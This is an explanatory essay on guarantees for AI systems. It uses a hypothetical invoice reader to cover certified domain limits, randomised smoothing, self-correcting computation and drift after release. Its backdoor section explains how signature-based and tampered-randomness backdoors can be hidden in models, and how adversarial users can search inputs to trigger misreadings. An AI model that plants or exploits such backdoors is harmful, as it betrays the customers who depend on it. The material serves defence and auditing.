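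A self-proving model has to supply evidence with each answer that will convince a fixed checker. Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The model answers 6 and adds the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, and so must divide 6, which means that no common divisor can be larger. The checker needs only a few multiplications and divisions, and no wrong answer can pass it. How often the model manages to supply valid evidence is still an average that someone has to measure. (Self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer, has no such guarantee, because the reviewer can repeat the mistake.)

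This doesn't carry over to the invoice reader, because no calculation on its output can prove what was printed on the page. The invoice reader could return every line of the invoice along with the balance, and a checker could confirm that the lines add up. That would catch many misreadings, but not one in which the invoice reader drops a line and returns the subtotal that matches the remaining lines.

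Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes semantic verification from computational verification. Semantic verification, which he doesn't attempt, would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct. Computational verification shows that an output meets a stated rule, given whatever the models in the system have supplied. In his design for agents, a language model proposes each action, and a small program has Lean check the action against written conditions before it is carried out.

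Koomullil tested the design by inserting unsafe actions into a controlled file system. The Lean-checked version blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target he had set in advance, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The Lean-checked version didn't block any legitimate deletions. The remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't rule them out, so the proofs were valid but the specification was incomplete. Koomullil notes that the log can be used to find which conditions to add, which is an advantage over a classifier that fails for no visible reason. This is one small test by the system's own designer, who works for the company behind it, so the 67% is weak evidence about other settings.

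### A guide model that never sees the prompt

Companies often want a chatbot to stick to one subject whatever users type. Filters and training can work against the attacks their designers tried, but people keep inventing new ones. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on off-topic responses that holds for every possible prompt.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable model L reads the user's prompt x and proposes a reply y. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject, gives the probability G(y) that it would have written y with no prompt at all. VALID releases a reply of N tokens only if

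L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k controls how strict the test is. If the reply fails, L can try again, up to T times in total, and after that the system declines.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that T is 1. If L's probability for y is above the limit, the system never releases y. If it is at or below the limit, the chance that the system releases y is the chance that L proposes it, which is at most the limit. With T attempts the chance is at most T times as large, so for every prompt

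P(system replies y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can manipulate L completely but can't change the bound for that reply, because G never receives the prompt.

Suppose, for example, that k allows L a probability up to 100 times G's for each token, and the system gets one attempt. If G gives each token of a 20-token reply about tax fraud a probability of 0.001, the system's probability of producing that reply is at most (100 × 0.001)²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If G gives each token of an equally long reply about headaches a probability of 0.05, the bound is 5²⁰, which is far above 1 and so doesn't restrict the reply.

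Emde and colleagues tested a medical version of VALID with Llama 3 8B and a 184-million-parameter guide, using general-knowledge questions and answers as the forbidden material. To measure how much VALID reduced medical performance, they counted a medical benchmark question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID would also have released the full correct answer.

| Highest allowed probability for any forbidden reply tested | Benchmark score |
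|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

They suggest that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year would need a limit of about 10⁻⁹. By that standard, the looser setting isn't strict enough, and the tighter one loses about a third of the correct answers. Allowing more attempts would recover some of those answers, and the bound would grow only in proportion to the number of attempts, T.

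The bigger weakness is that the bound applies to each reply separately. If an attacker would accept any of a trillion different replies about tax fraud, and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all forbidden replies, so they report the worst case over a finite test collection. The promise covers every prompt, but someone has to calculate a new bound for any reply outside that collection.

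The guide doesn't receive the question, so VALID might release an answer in the wrong context. A tax chatbot should be able to answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a report is due, but VALID might also release that answer to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide also captures meaning poorly and may not distinguish a sentence of good medical advice from its opposite, so VALID can keep a model on its subject but can't ensure that its answers are correct.

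### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

All of these guarantees concern a network's output or a piece of text. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues aims to cover the output's effects in the world as well. Its world model links outputs to their consequences, and its specification states which consequences are acceptable. Its verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, assuming the world model is accurate.

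If a version of Reader 3.2 also paid the bills it reads, its specification might be that customers pay exactly what they owe. The world model would then have to describe how the amount owed relates to what appears on the bill, including cases of disputed charges, forged invoices and discounts agreed by phone, and nobody knows how to write that description in full.

The main objection to the programme is that the properties people care about most are hard to specify formally. Researchers who build verifiers largely agree. Wadhwa and colleagues write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that deciding whether code is secure is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle every case. Their bounds hold only relative to the oracle they chose. Critics add that a specification can be precise and still wrong, and that a proof might then give people more confidence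 in the system than is warranted.

Automatic tests have the same weakness. Wadhwa and colleagues note that benchmarks use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles make the benchmarks unreliable too. But people can also judge test results. Two clerks can read a page and agree on the balance without a formal definition of "balance", because they only have to judge the pages in the sample, whereas a proof needs a definition that works for every page in advance.

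A more persuasive reply is that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can rule out particular disasters, and the world model can use deliberately cautious assumptions about what it leaves uncertain. Supporters of the framework can then aim for an upper limit on the probability of a serious harm instead of a proof of perfect behaviour. Emde and colleagues cite the prominent machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio as an advocate of such limits. The supporters also expect AI systems to do much of the laborious proof-writing. This is safe insofar as a kernel can check a proof from an untrusted source, though it can't check whether a specification from that source is the right one.

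Results so far support the narrow version of the programme more than the ambitious one. Lean's kernel has checked 46 statements in Koomullil's code, 17 of which depend on no axioms. But the system still relies on five assumptions that Lean can't prove, such as a model's judgement that two sentences mean the same thing or that a passage supports a claim. When he planted contradictions in retrieved evidence, his checks caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers, but the checks rely on another model to recognise a contradiction. His design helps auditors by making such assumptions visible, but someone still has to test them statistically.

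The supplier of the bill-paying system could guarantee that it never pays an account outside the customer's approved list and never sends more than £5,000 without a clerk's approval. A few lines of code can enforce both rules on every page, including one from a fraudster. A rule against paying the same invoice twice is weaker because it depends on the model reading the invoice number correctly. If the model misreads one digit, the second payment goes through.

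## Transforming inputs before they reach the model

An approved list can block a wrong payment, but it doesn't make Reader 3.2 better at reading scans. In the supplier's tests, the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.29% for digital invoices and 3.9% for scans. If a program could first turn each scan into something close to a digital invoice, Reader 3.2 might read scans almost as well as digital invoices. Such a program performs an input transformation, an automatic change to an input before the model receives it.

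The program might convert many equivalent inputs to one standard version, called a canonical form. It might instead make several random variations of an input, run the model on each and take a vote. Or it might split an input into parts of a kind that the supplier has already tested. None of these methods changes the model, but the supplier must also show that the transformation preserves the right answer.

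### An error budget for cleaned scans

Suppose a cleaning program straightens each scan, removes stains and redraws the text in sharp type. If the cleaned page still shows the right balance and the reader reads that page correctly, the answer is right. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(cleaning changes the balance) + P(reader misreads the cleaned page).

This holds even if both kinds of failure tend to occur on the same pages. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clerks compare a random sample of scans with their cleaned versions and estimate that the first probability is below 0.4%. They then check the reader's answers on the cleaned pages and estimate that the second is below 0.5%. The total is below 0.9%, so the supplier can promise 99% for scans. By the Bonferroni correction, each bound needs 97.5% confidence for the total to hold with 95%. If the clerks find no failures, the first bound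 requires 921 scans and the second requires 736, and the same scans can be used for both.

The second bound has to come from cleaned scans. A supplier can't add the 0.32% bound for digital invoices, which holds at 97.5% confidence, to 0.4% and claim a total of 0.72%, because those invoices came straight from billing software. A cleaned scan can have patchy letters, uneven spacing or faint traces of the stain, and a reader that rarely fails on digital invoices may fail often on such pages.

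Testing the whole system at once takes less work and is better for a promise about one fixed system. If the reader returns the right balance for all 332 of 332 scans after cleaning, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.9%. Separate bounds are useful when one part changes, because a new version of the reader needs only the second test. They also show which part to improve.

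Cleaning can also hide errors from the supplier's other safeguards. If the cleaner redraws a smudged 3 as a crisp 8, the reader will return the wrong balance with high confidence. An assessor that would have declined the smudged page will accept the crisp one, so the assessor should score the original scan. Straightening a page is much less likely to hide errors this way than redrawing its text. The supplier should use the mildest cleaning that gets the reader to the promised rate.

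### Putting requests into a standard form

Ordinary code can convert some inputs to an exact canonical form, such as turning both "3 April 2027" and "3rd Apr 27" into "2027-04-03". The model then receives the same text for every spelling, so its answers can differ only through randomness in its own output. Apart from that randomness, this guarantees consistency on every such input, although the shared answer can still be wrong. The conversion can also introduce errors. A program that always reads "3/4/27" as 3 April, as people in London do, will get the date wrong when someone in New York means 4 March.

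Whole requests are harder to standardize. A supplier can have a language model rewrite each one in the same style, but two paraphrases may still produce different rewrites, so rewriting can reduce the variation in wording but not remove it.

The figures in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) show how much a perfect rewriter could achieve, although the study was about choosing the best model for each question and didn't test such a rewriter. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each question without changing the correct answer, and six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, answered every version five times. On graduate-level science questions and mathematics problems, scores varied more between runs of the same version than between versions. On reading-comprehension questions, scores varied slightly more between versions (a variance of 0.043)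 than between runs (0.035).

If the total variance is the sum of those two parts, a rewriter that always produced the same wording would remove about 55% of the variance in reading comprehension and less than half in the other two subjects. The rest comes from the model's own randomness. Lower variance doesn't mean higher accuracy, because the model might handle the standard wording badly.

Correcting misspelt requests is more promising. In tests by Jang and colleagues, a model's decision about whether to look up documents changed in up to 55% of cases under at least one of two human-written rewordings. Spelling errors led some systems to skip a search they needed in up to 9.4% of cases. They also lowered one system's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, which a perfect spelling corrector could recover. A real corrector would make mistakes, and might take the film title *Mukhyamantri*,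 which appears in one of the test questions, for a typing error.

Rewriting can also lose the meaning of a request. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a user's question about whether a chatbot was human, one of the rephrasings no longer meant the same thing. If a rewriter did this to 1% of requests, it would cause all the failures that a 99% promise allows, and the main model could make no errors on the rest.

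A stricter design lets the rewriter choose only from a fixed list of requests, such as "Give the balance due on invoice number ___". The supplier writes every wording the model can receive, so it can test each one thoroughly. Requests that fit nothing on the list go to a person. The first term of the error budget is then the chance that the rewriter picks the wrong entry or fills in the blank incorrectly.

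Rewording a request can also change which model it is sent to. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, studied programs that send each request to one of several models. Programs that chose by comparing a request with similar stored ones often changed their choice when the wording changed. A language model that was simply asked to choose changed its choice much less often, even when the researchers misspelled words, paraphrased the request or padded it with irrelevant text. But a consistent choice can still be wrong, so the supplier has to measure how often the choice is wrong as well as how often it changes.

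### Splitting an input into tested parts

In Sato's tests, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 but failed on 127 × 82. A program could split that problem into 100 × 82 and 27 × 82, which are both within the tested range, and add the results to get the correct answer, 8,200 + 2,214 = 10,414. With longer numbers, the program could cut each one into blocks of two digits, so the model would only multiply numbers below 100. A calculator would do the job better, but the example shows that splitting requires parts of a tested kind and a reliable way to combine the answers.

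The errors also add up. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers, each split into ten blocks, takes 100 small products. If the model got each product wrong once in 10,000 attempts, the final answer could be wrong up to 1% of the time.

Documents rarely split so neatly. Reader 3.2 was tested on one-page invoices, but its bound doesn't apply to single pages cut from a customer's 12-page invoice, because those pages aren't draws from the class of one-page invoices. Most of them show no balance, and a subtotal carried forward at the foot of page 3 looks a lot like one. The supplier would have to test the model on such pages, and also test the rule that decides which page's answer to use.

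### Voting over noisy copies

Voting helps only when the model is right more than half the time. If the model is run five times on a page, the runs are independent and only one wrong answer is possible, then a model that is right 80% of the time on each run gives a correct majority 94% of the time. At 40% per run, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. Voting can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the inputs the model usually gets wrong.

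Randomised smoothing uses a vote to prove that the winning answer stays the same when someone changes the input slightly. It grew out of a long contest between researchers who make tiny changes to images to fool classifiers and researchers who try to defend against them. Several early defences cleaned the image first and seemed to work until researchers tried stronger attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that most defences without proofs failed in this way.

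Their method makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs the classifier on each copy. The system returns the label that wins the vote. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes in the long run, and no other label gets more than p_B. Then the winner is the same for every image within a distance

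R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this gives R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The result holds because two similar images produce clouds of noisy copies that largely overlap, so the votes can't differ by much. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes for the winning label when the image moves by a distance d. With two labels, even that classifier gives the winner a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A 99% share falls to 63% at d = 1 and to 50% at d = 1.16. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so the method works on networks much too large for the verifiers in the annual competition.

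However, nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the system must estimate them from a sample of votes. By the zero-failure formula, it takes 299 unanimous votes to show with 95% confidence that the winner's share is at least 99%, so certifying one answer would require running the model about 300 times. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius would grow only from 1.16 to about 1.7.

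The noise also makes the images harder to recognise. These are the results on the ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes:

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct label | Correct label, certified to this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Newer classifiers would probably do better, but more noise would still hide more of the image in exchange for a larger radius. The certificate also guarantees only that the label doesn't change, so a wrong label can have a large radius too. The share of correct labels is still an average over test images.

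For a scanned invoice, a radius of 1.16 covers very little. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white stays within the radius, but changing two does not, because the distance is then √2, or about 1.41. Moving the page sideways by one pixel changes thousands of pixels, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate helps only against faint tampering, like a verifier's proof about tiny changes in brightness.

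### Noise for text

Smoothing for text needs another kind of noise because a small random number can't be added to a word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens (roughly, words) at random. Its certificates cover a limited number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a token.

To see why deletion works, suppose each copy of a text loses 90% of its words and an attacker replaces one word. Deletion removes the replaced word from 90% of the copies, leaving them the same as they would have been without the attack. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most ten percentage points. With r replaced words, the change is at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. A label that started with 95% of the votes would keep at least 54% after five replacements, so it is certain to win. After six, the guaranteed share drops to 48%, and the certificate no longer holds.

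With only a tenth of the words left, a classifier may still recognise a long news article as sport, but it probably won't classify a one-line question correctly. AdaptDel therefore adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. Huang and colleagues report that on four language tasks it gives stronger certificates than a fixed rate, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

They report an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing about five more replacements produces an increase that large, because each one greatly multiplies the number of possible texts, and nearly all of the extra texts are gibberish.

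As with the verified boxes around sentences, some of the other texts the guarantee covers shouldn't get the same label. A single edit, such as inserting "not" into a film review, can turn praise into criticism. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to keep the meaning by replacing randomly chosen words with similar ones before the vote. This makes the noisy copies more natural, but the method then depends on judging well which words are similar.

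Voting is also simplest with only a few labels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that write text in response to an image and a prompt, and uses it to defend them against attacks. It leaves open how to choose suitable noise for the text prompts.

### From a good average to every input

Smoothing takes a vote only among inputs close to the original. If the model is wrong throughout that neighbourhood, the vote will be wrong too. For some mathematical functions, a program can avoid this by computing the answer from the model's outputs on inputs spread evenly over the whole class.

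Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed the method for ordinary programs that contain bugs. Let f be a linear function, which means that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To find f(x), pick a random number r and use

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose f(x) is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. A program computes f correctly for 100 of the 101 possible inputs but always fails on 40. Its failure rate is about 1% on average, but 100% for a user who needs f(40). That user can still find f(40) by picking r = 85 and running the program on 40 + r and r, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The sum 40 + 85 is 125, which reduces to 24. The program correctly returns f(24) = 67 and f(85) = 90. Their difference is −23, which reduces to 78, the remainder when 7 × 40 is divided by 101.

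Whatever x is, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. Each therefore has about a 1% chance of being the bad input, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user does the calculation with five independent values of r and takes the majority answer, which requires ten runs of the program, the chance of error falls to about 0.008%.

This turns an average guarantee into a guarantee for every input. The 2% applies to each x, including 40, because the randomness now comes from the user's choice of r instead of from which input arrives. The impossibility results for prediction sets and the difficulty of verifying large networks don't prevent this, because f has a known structure and the user never looks inside the program.

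The method also works for some functions that aren't linear. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) lists several, including multiplication of whole numbers and of matrices. To multiply x by y, the user splits each at random into two parts, has the program multiply each part of x by each part of y, and adds the four products. If the program fails on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four products are right at least three-quarters of the time, so a vote over repeated random splits still works.

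The same structure lets the user test the program without knowing the correct answers. The user picks random a and b and checks whether P(a) + P(b) = P(a + b), where P is the program. This metamorphic test gives a stronger result than most. As *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) explains, if the program differs from every linear function on at least a small share ε of inputs, the check fails with probability at least proportional to ε. A program that always returns zero would pass, because the zero function is linear, so the user also checks that P(z + 1) exceeds P(z) by the right amount, which is 7 in the example.

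Most language tasks have nothing like this structure. The user would need a way to turn any question, however unusual, into several others that look like random draws from the whole class, and a simple rule for combining the answers. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) requires that rule to be much faster than computing the function itself, since otherwise the user wouldn't need the program.

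Paraphrases don't meet the first condition. A paraphrase of a hard legal question is still hard, so a model that fails on the original may fail on every version. The number x + r, by contrast, gives no information about x to anyone who doesn't know r. Nobody knows how to "add" a random invoice to a smudged one so that the result looks like any other invoice and the balance can be recovered by subtraction. Even for mathematical functions, experts used to derive each reduction by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a program that searches for reductions automatically, but the program still has to find an exact mathematical relation.

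### Backdoors that no test can find

A customer who buys a model also has to consider that the supplier may have planted errors on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company can secretly tell applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

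The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer only if the signature is valid.

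A random input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. A bank could test millions of cases, or have experts search for faults, and still learn nothing about the backdoor.

Someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the signature checker. A second construction prevents this for networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of those random numbers. No efficient inspection can then distinguish the result from an honest model, even with access to all the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only these simple networks, which are very different from a modern language model.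 Other people can also exploit this backdoor more easily, because anyone who sees one input before and after the secret change can apply the same change to other inputs.

Such a backdoor doesn't make an average guarantee false. If Reader 3.2 had one, the bound of 0.52% would still be right for ordinary invoices, because they would practically never trigger the backdoor. But the promise would fail for a customer who received invoices from someone with the key. Testing on a random sample therefore can't support a guarantee about every input when the supplier may be dishonest.

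The result also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method produces models that are immune to small changes in the input, and a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored model that nobody can distinguish from them. A verifier that runs in a reasonable time and never certifies the backdoored model can't reliably certify the honest ones either, because otherwise people could use its verdicts to tell them apart.

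Backdoors that enter through training data are less powerful. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns from those labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule was easy to install and reconstruct, but a rule designed to be hard to learn could not be installed or reconstructed.

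This is only partly reassuring, because the defender first has to obtain representative triggers, and Kaneko doesn't claim that this is easy. The argument also doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, in which the attacker controls the random numbers or writes directly into the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a customer can get rid of a backdoor that nobody can detect, which it compares to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The method is a version of random self-reduction. The customer works out the answer for a suspicious input only from the model's responses to random inputs, which almost never trigger the backdoor.

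Smoothing can't reliably neutralise backdoors. The 2022 paper shows that averaging over noisy copies of an input works if the noise is much larger than the secret change that triggers the backdoor. But a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. As the 2024 paper points out, the company can also corrupt the model's answers for the entire neighbourhood of one chosen input, and the overall accuracy would barely change.

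The formula for linear functions needs adjusting for typical data. Suppose a model estimates an amount of money from 20 numbers, each within a fixed range, and the true relationship is close to linear. If the customer subtracts a random input from the suspicious one, the result may fall outside those ranges, where the model was never accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random inputs on a straight line with the suspicious one, chosen so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. The customer runs the model on both and extends the line through the two answers to the suspicious input. The customer repeats this several times and takes the median result as the final estimate.

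This requires no labelled examples, and the number of questions to the model doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But extending a line magnifies small errors. With n input numbers, the basic method guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. To guarantee an estimate within £100 from 20 numbers, the model must be accurate to within 25p on most inputs. A second version reduces the growth in error if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

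Someone who knows that the relationship is nearly linear may have little reason to buy a model, since with 20 inputs, a few dozen labelled examples might be enough to fit a new one. The repair saves more labelled data when there are thousands of inputs, but that is also when the basic version requires the most accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that a repair is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training from scratch. They also give versions for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, and they present the work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems.

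The guarantee depends on assumptions about the true answers and how inputs are distributed, but not on the honesty of the model's supplier. The customer can use a modest random sample to check that the model is accurate on average. It may be harder to check that the true answers are a nearly linear function of the inputs, and this assumption is false for the balance on an invoice.

A customer who can't use self-reduction can still make a backdoor harder to trigger by converting inputs to a canonical form. In one of the paper's examples, a tax evader activates a backdoor by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". A program that rewrites every address in the same format would remove that signal. The attacker could move the signal to another part of the form, so the customer would have to standardise or remove everything the model doesn't need. If the attacker had only 20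 yes-or-no choices left on a given form, the customer could test all of the roughly one million versions. But a fraudster who writes an invoice also chooses its reference number, item descriptions and amounts, and the amounts can't be removed.

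## Keeping the promise after release, and who pays when it fails

The promise for Reader 3.2 covers a stated mix of pages, one exact system and six months of use. In those six months, customers may send different pages, a provider may change the model, and people may learn which pages Reader 3.2 gets wrong. Any of these can make the promise false even though the original test was sound. The supplier needs a way to notice each change and a plan for dealing with it. If the supplier notices too late, someone has to pay for the wrong balances.

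### A different mix of pages

In the test, the reader failed on 0.11% of digital invoices and 2.0% of scans. (As before, all the invoice figures are invented.) When a tenth of a customer's pages are scans, the overall failure rate is 0.3%. When half are scans, it is about 1.06%, so the 99% promise is false even though the reader hasn't changed. At these rates, the promise fails once scans exceed 47% of pages. But if we use the upper bounds from the test, 0.32% for digital pages and 4.3% for scans, the overall rate passes 1% at 17% scans, so between 17% and 47% the promise may be true but the supplier can't show it.

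A program can count scans without knowing any balances, so this change is easy to detect. The supplier can often calculate the new failure rate by reweighting the old results. As in importance sampling, each test page gets a weight w, its probability in the new mix divided by its probability in the test. For a customer with half scans, each scanned test page counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each digital page 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The six failed scans and three failed digital pages give (6 × 5 + 3 × 0.56) / 3,000, which is 1.06% again. This estimate is less precise than the original because only 300 scans now make up half the total weight. By a standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², it is about as precise as an estimate from 1,080 pages drawn from the new mix.

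Reweighting works only if each kind of page is as hard as before and has the same right answer. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish covariate shift, a change in which inputs arrive, from concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. Suppose a popular billing program used to print "Total" beside the amount after any deposit was subtracted, but an update moved the label to the amount before subtraction. The pages look the same, but the model now returns the wrong balance, and reweighting last year's results cannot reveal the error.

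Reweighting also fails for kinds of page that the test didn't contain. Suppose a customer's staff start photographing invoices with their phones and saving the photos as PDF files, which pass the check on resolution. Calculating a weight for these pages would mean dividing by their share of the test, which is zero. If photos make up 5% of the new mix, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.3%, if the reader never misreads a photo, to 5.3%, if it always does. The supplier has to improve the membership test so that it catches photos, send them to a clerk, and collect a fresh sample before promising anything about them. Prediction sets have the same weakness, because pages from a new mix are no longer exchangeable with the calibration pages.

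### A different system behind the same name

Many suppliers build their products on models they rent and access over the internet. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers' programs call. A supplier may not know that there is a new version of the model, whereas it can choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software library. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, a new system prompt and quantisation (storing the parameters with fewer digits) among the possible changes.

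*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides the best count of how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, researchers sent a tiny request to each of 189 rented models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of a single token. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. All but three of the changes affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A jump in a probability is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse.

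A model's behaviour can change greatly after release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. One model tested on two dates doesn't show how common such reversals are. But if a supplier had based a promise on the first test, that promise would have described a system that no longer existed by the second. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that compliance documents can likewise describe a version that customers aren't getting.

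To detect such changes, the supplier can send the same set of pages to the model every day and compare the answers. The supplier first needs to know how often an unchanged model gives a different answer to the same input. In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At 2.8%, 28 changed answers out of 1,000 would be normal, while 60 would be strong evidence of an update.

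When the supplier knows that a new version is coming, it can compare the two before switching. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of behavioural drift,

D = P(old version's outcome on x ≠ new version's outcome on x),

estimated on a permanent set of test requests and accompanied by a fresh set of unfamiliar ones. In *RADE* an outcome is a type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person, so D misses a change from one answer to another. For invoices, the supplier can compare the balances themselves. The new version's failure rate can then exceed the old one's by at most D, because a page on which both give the same balance is right for both or wrong for both.

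This also saves clerks' time. Suppose versions 3.2 and 3.3 disagree on 20 of 3,000 fresh pages. Clerks read only those 20 and find that 3.3 is right on 12 and 3.2 on the other eight. Since the versions agree on the remaining 2,980 pages, the new one makes four fewer errors overall. The supplier should make the same comparison after editing its own instructions, because changing even one line can alter the reader's behaviour as much as a provider's update can.

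### Identical requests with different answers

Even if nobody changes anything, the same page can produce different balances on different days. Part of the cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

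*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why that order varies. Servers process requests in batches for speed, and the batch size can determine how the software groups its additions. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch size, but a user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same time. The variation remains at temperature zero because it arises before the model picks a token.

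A server's answers to the same request can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and tested the effect of caching, in which a server reuses work from an earlier request that began with the same text. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the order of the arithmetic. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the serving software changed. That is the maximum, and caching was only one of several mechanisms behind it, but it is far more variation than a 99% promise allows.

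*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small numerical differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers also varied less than long ones. An invoice reader that returns about ten tokens should therefore be fairly stable on clear pages and vary mostly on smudged digits. The supplier could run doubtful pages twice and decline any that produce different balances.

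Providers can remove the batching effect with software that always adds numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls this a poor fit for real services because it slows down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. It is cheaper for the supplier to test the reader through the same service its customers use, at both busy and quiet times. The measured failure rate then includes the random variation, so the variation doesn't threaten the promise.

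### Users who adapt to the system

A random sample of pages doesn't represent people who change what they send to exploit the model. A dishonest contractor with access to an invoice-reading model could try up to a hundred slightly different layouts until the model reads £1,350 as £7,350. If each layout had an independent 1% chance of working, he would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. He would then use the successful layout every month, and the model would misread nearly all his invoices. The random sample would contain few or none of them.

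Honest users adapt too. Staff who notice that the reader can handle crooked scans may stop straightening pages, and clerks who rarely find an error may stop checking for errors.

In *Insuring Generative AI*, the German reinsurer Munich Re (a company that insures other insurers) suggests simulating many attacks on a model's private data and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. This testing helps, but the estimate is sound only if real attackers resemble the simulated ones. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues can also cover hostile prompts, but only while the mix of prompts stays the same, and an attacker has a strong reason to change it as soon as the old attacks stop working.

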